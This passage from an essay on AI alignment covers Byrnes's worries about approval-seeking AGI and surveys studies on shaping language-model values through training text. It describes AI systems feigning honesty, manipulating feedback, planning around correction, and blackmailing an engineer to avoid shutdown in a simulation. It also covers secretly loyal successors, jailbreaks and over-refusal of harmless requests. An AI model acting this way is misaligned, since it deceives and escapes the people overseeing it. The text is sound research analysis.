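Suppose Hugh is pleased on 100 occasions. On 90 of them the AGI told him the truth, and on the other 10 it told him something false that he believed. It came across as honest all 100 times, so coming across as honest predicts Hugh's approval better than being honest does. Byrnes thinks coming across as honest is also easier to learn, because how the AGI comes across directly affects what Hugh does next. The programmers can choose whom the AGI admires, but they have little control over what it learns to do for that person's approval.

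More training could make this worse. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that continued learning tends to make an AGI's motives fit its reward function too closely, including the function's mistakes. If human feedback is part of the reward, the AGI may find that it can force people to give good feedback.

The programmers could try to stop this kind of learning early, while the AGI is still honest for good reasons. Byrnes doubts that it would learn sincere honesty before it learned to manage appearances. Stopping also creates a problem, because the AGI would go on learning about the world and its old lessons might no longer fit. An AGI that learned not to lie in conversation might later have to decide whether it is lying when it chooses what news a million people see.

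Byrnes has more hope for the desire-first pathway. He would make the AGI dislike confusion and enjoy understanding things, and he hopes it would then come to take pride in being honest and clear with others, as he thinks he did. But an agent can love finding out the truth and have no wish to share it, as a spy might. Byrnes says that any capable agent will want to avoid confusion, whatever its goals, so this dislike doesn't make the AGI safer until it becomes part of the AGI's pride in itself. He isn't sure how that happens in people. He calls the whole plan convoluted and admits that he may like it partly because it would produce an AGI with a temperament like his own.

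### What power might do to the wish for approval

People usually want approval from others who could catch them misbehaving. A superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, might have nothing to fear from anyone. Byrnes, arguing as a pessimist, says such an AI could find ways to lie with no imaginable risk of being caught. If it mainly wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so they could adore it even more.

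His optimist replies that people also care how they would look to someone they can't influence. Some try to live up to Jesus or a cartoon character, and they don't plan to brainwash the cartoon character into liking them because it doesn't exist. People with this motive want to be a certain sort of person now, which gives them no reason to seize control of their admirers. The pessimist answers that such pride may last only if real people occasionally reinforce it, and that unchecked power tends to corrupt. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, since he led Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble.

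One politician is weak evidence, especially since Lee never had absolute power and historians could dispute his humility. The optimist's argument about design is stronger. If people need occasional reminders from others to stay honest, something in the brain must make the reminders necessary, and programmers might be able to change it in an AI. But nobody knows what that mechanism is, and the pessimist suspects that any mind that keeps learning would need the reminders. Byrnes concludes that motives of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the AI acquires them in the right way.

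Approval would also have to compete with sympathy. An AI that only wanted people to feel good might strap everyone to a table and give them heroin. Byrnes relies on Approval Reward to prevent this, since it would make the AI care about what people want as well as how they feel. He argues that very strong sympathy would override every other motive and very weak sympathy would do nothing, so some strength in between should be useful without being dangerous. That doesn't follow, because sympathy might become dangerous before it became strong enough to be useful, and the right strength might change as the AI gained power.

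In the comments on *6 reasons*, Byrnes says he didn't mean to suggest that building an AGI with Approval Reward is definitely a great plan. Another commenter doubts that there is a problem to solve, since developers already seem to be building sophisticated AI that doesn't behave like a ruthless maximizer.

Developers normally test a design by watching what the AI does and changing the rewards or the training if something goes wrong. Byrnes expects this method to fail once an AI can foresee the correction and plan around it. Before then, an AI may behave well because it takes pride in good behaviour or because people can still switch it off. To tell which, developers would have to watch how it behaved when nobody could stop it.

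## Experiments that shape a model's values through its training text

Developers can train several versions of a language model from scratch on text that differs in one respect, then compare how they behave. This is close to raising the same child twice and changing only the stories she hears, which nobody can do. Such experiments can test whether training on text about good conduct changes how a model behaves, and whether the change lasts.

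### Stories about well-behaved AI

Much of what people write about AI is alarming. A model trained to predict this text might learn that AI systems scheme against people, and then behave that way itself when told it is an AI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by training models on about 550 billion tokens each. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns.

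The researchers trained one version of the model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed text about AI and hostile portrayals of other intelligent non-human beings, together about 9% of the total. They trained the remaining two on the ordinary text plus documents written by other language models, such as news articles, research papers and film plots. These documents made up about 1% of the training text, and described AI systems misbehaving when a lot was at stake in one version and behaving well, often after considering the alternative, in the other.

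The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals the developers wrote down or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values. The misaligned action always brings something useful for almost any goal, such as more resources or a way to avoid being shut down. They asked each question in eight formats to reduce the effect of wording and option order.

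The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The researchers generated no documents about the other 1,503 questions, which came from textbooks, so these held-out questions test whether what a model learns from the documents carries over to other situations. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action before any post-training.

| Training text | Questions the documents covered | Held-out questions |
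|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The documents about well-behaved AI had a large effect, including on the held-out questions. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model that picked at random would score 50%, so scores of 45% and 51% both show little preference. The bad examples also made no difference on the held-out questions. Removing text about AI helped, but the filter removed friendly and neutral passages as well as frightening ones, so we can't tell which kind had caused the harm. The researchers trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

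All four models then went through the same post-training, which used about two million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still picked the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose training included documents about well-behaved AI. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of those documents, because the safety examples in post-training mostly covered people misusing a model rather than a model seeking power.

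Oddly, the model trained on text about misbehaving AI behaved better after post-training than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can more easily correct bad conduct that a model has already learned to represent. Training on documents about well-behaved AI slightly lowered average scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning, by two to four percentage points.

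### From the first token or near the end

Retraining a model from scratch is expensive, so developers want to know whether they can add such documents late. Tice and colleagues also tried adding them only during midtraining, a shorter stage on selected text that made up about the last tenth of training before post-training. In another version, they added the documents in a final 1% after that. Both late versions were trained on only about a tenth as many of the added documents, yet before post-training their choices changed more than those of the model trained on them throughout. After post-training, the model trained on them throughout did slightly better, with 13.2% misaligned choices against 15.2% for the version that got the documents last.

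Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. Their experiment puts into practice the idea of model raising, which one of them, Roland Aydin, had proposed with others. The team wrote a constitution, a document setting out the values they wanted, and had another model write short first-person reflections based on it. They inserted these reflections into about a tenth of the training documents, choosing equal volumes of harmful and harmless text. A hateful web page, for example, would include a first-person explanation of what was wrong with it.

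One version trained on the reflections from the first token, and another only in midtraining. The late version processed the annotated documents a second time but learned only from the reflections in them, so by the end both versions had learned from exactly the same text. This comparison is stricter than that of Tice and colleagues, whose late versions trained on fewer added documents.

The models then faced dilemmas that their training had never targeted. In one, an AI discovers that someone fabricated trial results for a life-saving drug. It can report this, or hide it so that patients keep getting the drug. Among models with 3 billion parameters, the one that started reading reflections early chose the risky option less often than the one that started late, by 19 percentage points, and less often than one that had read none, by 18 points. The late reflections therefore brought no benefit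 on these dilemmas. The early model's choices put truthfulness and justice first, while the others favoured learning and creativity.

Midtraining was enough to teach resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into helping with something harmful. The late version did at least as well as the early one.

When the models had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on a fifth as much text, the early model led by only about 4 points on the dilemmas. Minder and colleagues infer that starting early matters more as training grows. That may be right, but they compared only two sizes. Tice and colleagues' models were larger than both and still got most of the benefit late in training.

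Differences between the texts could explain the disagreement. The documents about well-behaved AI describe choices much like those in the test, so a model may do best if it has read them recently. The reflections comment on ordinary web pages, and a model may need longer to learn a general outlook from them and apply it to a drug trial. The voice may matter too, since third-person reflections hardly improved how well the smaller models followed the constitution. Giving both kinds of text to the same models, early and late in training, would help settle the question.

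A third experiment, by Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, suggests that the best time to introduce safety material also depends on how people use the model. Their 1.7-billion-parameter models trained only on harmless text until the safety material began, after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. This material included rewritten versions of harmful pages, examples of refusals, and harmful passages marked with a warning tag. In ordinary use, the models that started at 20% or 60% were often the hardest to get harmful answers from. Starting at 0% was best when the researchers steered the model away from the tag, by repeatedly discarding the half of its draft continuations most likely to lead to it. Models that started earlier also trained on more safety material, but more material did not consistently make the models safer, which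 suggests that timing had some effect of its own.

### Lessons, examples and reasons

Like parents, developers can combine examples with reasons. For *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) started with raw web pages, then rewrote many of the harmful ones to explain the harm. For instance, they turned a postcard of a lynching into a conversation in which a parent tells a child about racism. Next they added dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and says why. Finally, they had a model turn such dialogues into articles that teach a moral lesson, which they called moral education. The model has nobody to argue with when it trains on these articles, unlike students who discuss Heinz and the drug in class.

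The researchers tested each model after further training on school mathematics, because even harmless training like this can undo a model's safety training. The figures measure how often harmful requests succeeded.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Only the safest web pages | 43.8% |
| Raw web pages | 38.8% |
| With harmful pages rewritten | 33.6% |
| With refusals added | 25.1% |
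| With moral education added | 20.0% |

Maini and colleagues say that moral education brought the largest gain, but their figures show a larger drop for refusals (8.5 percentage points) than for moral education (5.1). They also added the materials in only one order, so moral education might have looked more or less useful if it had come first. They suggest that the model begins to internalize principles, but a model that simply refuses more would get the same score. There is some sign of this in tests by Minder and colleagues, where the finished model refused 33% of harmless requests, compared with 14% to 17% for their own small models.

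The first row of the table doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that removing text about AI made models better, because the two results come from different filters and different tests. A model that has never read about crime may not recognize a criminal request. Removing text about scheming AI has a different effect, since it leaves the model fewer examples of scheming to imitate.

The best evidence that reasons matter comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In an earlier simulation, some AI models had blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first tried to fix this by training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resists a very similar temptation. Across three tests involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, the rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%.

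They then generated new transcripts with added instructions, such as to be open about uncertainty and to oppose deception, and removed the instructions before training. The AI in these transcripts behaved as well as in the earlier ones, but it more often discussed its values and why the tempting action was wrong. Training on the best of these sets cut misconduct to about 3%. The instructions may have improved the answers in other ways, so the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of giving reasons.

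In another set of transcripts, less like the tests, the user faces the dilemma, such as whether to get round a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and the AI gives advice. Three million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of the temptation transcripts, and the model also behaved better in a broader assessment. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution more closely, misconduct was 19%.

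This looks like the result Hoffman hoped parents would get by explaining, since a lesson taught with a reason carried over to situations outside the lesson. The comparison is loose, though, because Hoffman's method relies on a child's innate distress, and nobody has shown that Claude has anything similar.

### A new value or a different character

Perhaps such text doesn't give a model new values. *The Persona Selection Model*, by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic (2026), sets out an account that many others had already discussed. On this account, a model learns in pretraining to simulate a vast range of characters, or personas, because predicting a speech or a quarrel in a novel requires some idea of the people in it. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to.

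On this account, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Researchers have found that a model trained to slip security flaws into people's code may start generating statements that it wants to harm humans. The code doesn't mention harming anyone, but a person who sabotages code is more likely than others to be malicious, so the model comes to play a more malicious character. The effect disappears if the user asks for insecure code in the same examples, because writing it is then just following instructions. Marks and colleagues compare this difference to the one between praising a child for bullying and praising her for playing a bully in the school play.

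The persona selection model explains several of the earlier results well. If it is right, stories about well-behaved AI would change how the model expects an AI to behave, and therefore how it plays one. When Kutasov and colleagues gave the AI in their simulation a name other than Claude, it behaved worse, as if the model were playing a character that safety training had not reached. Training on stories of admirable AI characters, together with documents about Claude's constitution, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories did not target blackmail.

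The early reflections improved choices in the dilemmas only if post-training used conversations in the same voice. Minder and colleagues interpret this as attaching the Assistant to a character the model had already learned. They also removed every post-training example that cited certain articles of the constitution. The model trained on the early reflections still cited those articles about a fifth as often as it otherwise would, while a model trained without the reflections never did.

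Whether a model has gained a new value or is only playing a different character affects what could go wrong, even though it behaves better either way. A value should hold in any new situation where it applies. But if the model is playing a character, a strange name or a dramatic plot might bring out another one, and the model can still simulate the villains it learned in pretraining. Tice and colleagues found that their documents didn't stop narrow training, of the kind done with insecure code, from causing bad behaviour more broadly.

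The persona account can explain almost any result after the fact, which is a weakness. When good examples work, it can say they selected a good character, and when they fail, that they suggested the wrong one. It does make some risky predictions, because an AI pursuing goals that no human or fictional character would have would be evidence against it. Marks and colleagues are themselves unsure how complete the account is. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a coin toss decides between a task it prefers and a harmful one, and asked it to continue the text in the user's voice. In one case, the coin landed on the preferred task in 88% of the model's continuations, and the results tended the same way in other cases. The model before post-training showed no such bias. Apparently, either the Assistant's preferences affected text written in the user's voice, or something other than the Assistant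 has preferences too.

### Which stage installs values

If post-training only picks from what pretraining supplied, values should be hard to add late and easy to lose. Jiaming Ji and colleagues found something like this in *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024). They measured how well a model could compress different sets of text, which depends on how well it predicts them. When they trained an aligned model further, its ability to compress the small alignment dataset declined much more than its ability to compress the huge pretraining dataset. They call this tendency to revert toward pretraining "elasticity", and it was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. But they did not track it systematically through every stage of a model's training.

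Research on cultural values also suggests that later training hides what a model learned earlier more than it erases it. In *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026) asked 26 models survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Models often refused to answer questions on sensitive subjects, such as domestic violence. The researchers then examined the probabilities the model assigned to each possible answer as it refused. These matched the survey answers of people in the country slightly better than the answers models gave freely, scoring 0.718 against 0.690, where 1 is a perfect match.

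In one model with 32 billion parameters, refusals on sensitive questions rose from 9% to 19% to 36% over three successive stages of post-training, while the answers it did give became no less accurate. When the researchers suppressed the internal signal that leads to refusal, the model gave the answers it had withheld. The study shows that a model can retain knowledge of people's values even when it refuses to answer questions about them. It is weaker evidence about any values the model itself holds, because a model can know what most Algerians think about divorce without agreeing with them.

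Models may partly take on the values of the culture that produced them. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) found that two American and two Chinese models broadly differed in the same directions as American and Chinese people do, whether prompted in English or Chinese. For instance, the American models tended to agree that countries should ban unpaid internships, while the Chinese models tended to disagree. But the comparison used only statements on which the two groups of models disagreed, so it overstates the contrast. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 106 models and found that the advanced ones have values very similar to each other's and unlike those of any country. Both findings could be right, since models may differ a little by country and still resemble each other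 more than they resemble people anywhere. Neither shows which stage of training is responsible, because a developer's culture can influence both the choice of pretraining text and the choice of answers to reward.

Minder and colleagues found more direct evidence by training their finished models further on 60,000 examples of chemistry teaching. All the models then followed the constitution less well and made worse choices in the dilemmas, but those trained on the reflections from the first token still did better than the others. Every model also became much easier to jailbreak, with the success rate of one simple kind of attack rising from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Mixing 3,000 of the old safety examples into the chemistry data restored most of what the models had lost. If that holds for larger models, developers could preserve the effects of earlier training by mixing a few old examples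 into later training, at least while they control that training.

Reinforcement learning is a harder test, because it rewards results and developers now use a lot of it. In the Anthropic experiments, the benefits of documents about Claude's constitution survived reinforcement learning, and the model continued to improve. But that training rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. Minder and colleagues cite a 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment blog as evidence that reinforcement learning can erode a model's alignment. They have not yet tested whether their own models' values would survive it. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

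No single stage of training seems to instill values by itself. Pretraining supplies the characters a model can play and much of its understanding of right and wrong, but a few million tokens of good advice near the end of training greatly changed how Claude behaved. What a model learns late may also be easier to remove, though so far the evidence for this is stronger for refusals than for values.

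### What a multiple-choice answer shows

Several of these results depend on which of a few options a model favours. This format lets researchers ask thousands of questions, swap the order of the options, and hold some questions back. A drop from 40% to 6% on held-out questions is too large to be explained by the questions' wording, and it shows that the documents changed something fairly general.

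A forced choice can also hide what a model would do if it could write freely. Small models often hedge or refuse when they write freely, so Minder and colleagues compare the probabilities that a model gives to the options. Suppose a model gives 2% to reporting the fabricated trial, 1% to hiding it, and 97% to various ways of not answering. The method records that it would report the fraud, but in a real conversation it would nearly always avoid the question. Zhang and colleagues found that small changes in wording can also flip a model's answers on matters of opinion, so a single answer is very weak evidence of its views.

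Even when a model answers consistently, it may be making a prediction rather than expressing a preference. Tice and colleagues say their questions measure how the model predicts an AI assistant will behave. A model that has read thousands of documents in which AI systems accept being shut down will predict that the next one does too. A schoolboy can likewise tick "I would own up" because he knows what the teacher wants, or because he has just read a story in which the hero owned up.

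The blackmail simulation tests conduct more directly, because the model has to act over several steps without a list of options. Claude Sonnet 4 also finished pretraining before Anthropic published the scenario, so it can't have learned the right answer by reading about the test. After training on the advice transcripts, the model considered blackmail but rejected it as a betrayal of basic ethical principles. Training had rewarded it for writing good reasons, however, so we can't assume that this reason explains its decision.

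The researchers could change what the model expects of AI systems to see whether it is acting on a preference or only predicting what such systems do. They could show the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI convincing news reports that most AI systems now resist shutdown and that their developers approve. If it then resisted too, the training documents had mainly taught it what AI systems usually do. If it still accepted shutdown, that would be better evidence of a value, though it might only have treated the reports as another test.
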